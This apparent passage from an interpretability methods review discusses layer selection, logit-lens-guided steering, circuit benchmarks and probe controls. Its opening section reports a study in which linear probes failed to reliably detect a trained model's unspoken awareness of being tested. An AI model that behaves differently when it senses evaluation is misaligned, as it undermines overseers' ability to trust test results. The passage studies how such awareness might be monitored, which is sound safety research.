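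They also chose layers for their ten linear probes using labeled reasoning from the original model, then froze those layers before applying the probes to the model they had trained. They put 12 neutral directions, unrelated to testing, through the same layer selection. Just before the reasoning, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.661, while the 95th percentile for the neutral directions was 0.692. Without this control, 0.661 could be mistaken for weak but real detection. Eight of the 110 combinations of probe and position beat the neutral directions' 95th percentile, but with so many comparisons, a few should do so by chance.

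The chosen layers also show why a single best layer can mislead. For a probe built from one pair of prompts, the selected layer was 18 at the last token of the user's message and 57 shortly afterward, just before the reasoning. The best layer may differ between the two positions, or many layers may have scored about the same and small differences decided the choice. A full layer profile would show whether the scores were that close.

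Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably detects unspoken awareness of being tested. This result provides little evidence about the band itself, because they didn't compare the lens readouts from L38 to L92 with those from other layers. They also studied only one trained model.

Another way to avoid circularity is to choose a layer with one kind of measurement and test it with another. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes steering at the layer where the logit lens most often ranks the correct answer first. This choice uses task labels but not the steering results.

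Most of the evidence concerns which concepts a researcher can steer at all. Across 24 families of prompts and five models, a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy and its largest steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with both values near zero. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 to 0.52 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

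The evidence about choosing a layer is much thinner. Billa compared the chosen layer with the best of all 26 layers on five families in one model, Gemma-2-2B. The figures are increases in the probability of the target word:

| Family | Best of all layers | Logit-lens choice | Always layer 24 | Trained probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | Not reported |
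| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | Not reported |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the steering layer with the logit lens works clearly better than choosing it with the trained probe or steering at the middle layer, a common habit that had almost no effect on these tasks. But always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, works as well as the logit lens on three of the five families. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore comes from steering late, and the logit lens adds a little on the other two families.

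The table also excludes the final layer as a candidate for the logit lens. When Billa included it, the method chose that layer for geography and produced only 0.1% of the best effect. Excluding it is sensible, since the logit lens behaves oddly there in several models, but the exclusion still needs testing on models outside the five families where the problem was found. The steering directions weren't independent of the test either, because each was applied to prompts that had helped define it. For analogies, only three prompts represented the target word. All the answers are single tokens, so the method still needs testing on longer answers.

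Billa also shuffled the steering effects among the layers of each family 10,000 times, and no shuffle matched the real correlation of 0.78 with logit-lens accuracy. But this test exaggerates the evidence, because shuffling turns a smooth curve into a jagged one, and jagged curves rarely correlate as strongly by chance as smooth ones do. The same problem applies to any layer profile. Billa acknowledges the problem and reports that a correlation of 0.51 remains after removing a straight-line trend with depth. But subtracting a straight line can't remove a sharp rise that both curves share in the last quarter of the network. Sliding one curve along the other, instead of shuffling it, would keep both smooth.

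MIB uses the same data and scoring for every method, which makes methods easier to compare. One part of the benchmark tests how well methods find the circuit behind a task, meaning the connections between the model's components that perform it. The score is the average gap between the circuit's behavior and the full model's across many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. Randomly chosen circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75, and the best method overall scored 0.00 to 0.22. These methods clearly find something real about the models, but connections are much narrower targets than a band of layers.

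Even with these splits, the choice of layer can inflate a result. For the part of MIB that locates variables, Mueller and colleagues report both the average over layers and the best layer. When they replaced the whole activation in Qwen-2.5 to change its answer to a multiple-choice question, the average was 35% and the best layer reached 99%. The 99% is unimpressive because patching the last token works near the end of any model. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, the best layer in Gemma-2 reached 44% with one method, but they consider the Gemma-2 results no better than chance. Reporting the average next to the best layer makes both problems easier to notice.

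In the BlackboxNLP contest run by Arad and colleagues, one team used bootstrapping to choose which connections to include in a circuit. It resampled the training prompts and dropped any connection that helped the task in some samples and hurt it in others. The resulting circuits, which the team also refined in other ways, were among the closest to the full model on several tasks. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, they did worse than a standard method, scoring 0.45 against 0.14, where lower is better. Only four teams entered, so the contest doesn't settle which approach works best. A similar filter for bands would keep only the layers that fall inside the band in nearly every resample.

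MIB also includes a test that researchers could adapt to bands. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method found the right connections. Measuring the exact effect of every connection separately did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.28 against 0.44 for random scores. They suggest that the method may have had too few examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when several connections change together. For bands, a researcher could teach a model a new task while training only layers 20 to 30. The learned changes would then be in those layers, so a method that located them elsewhere would be wrong.
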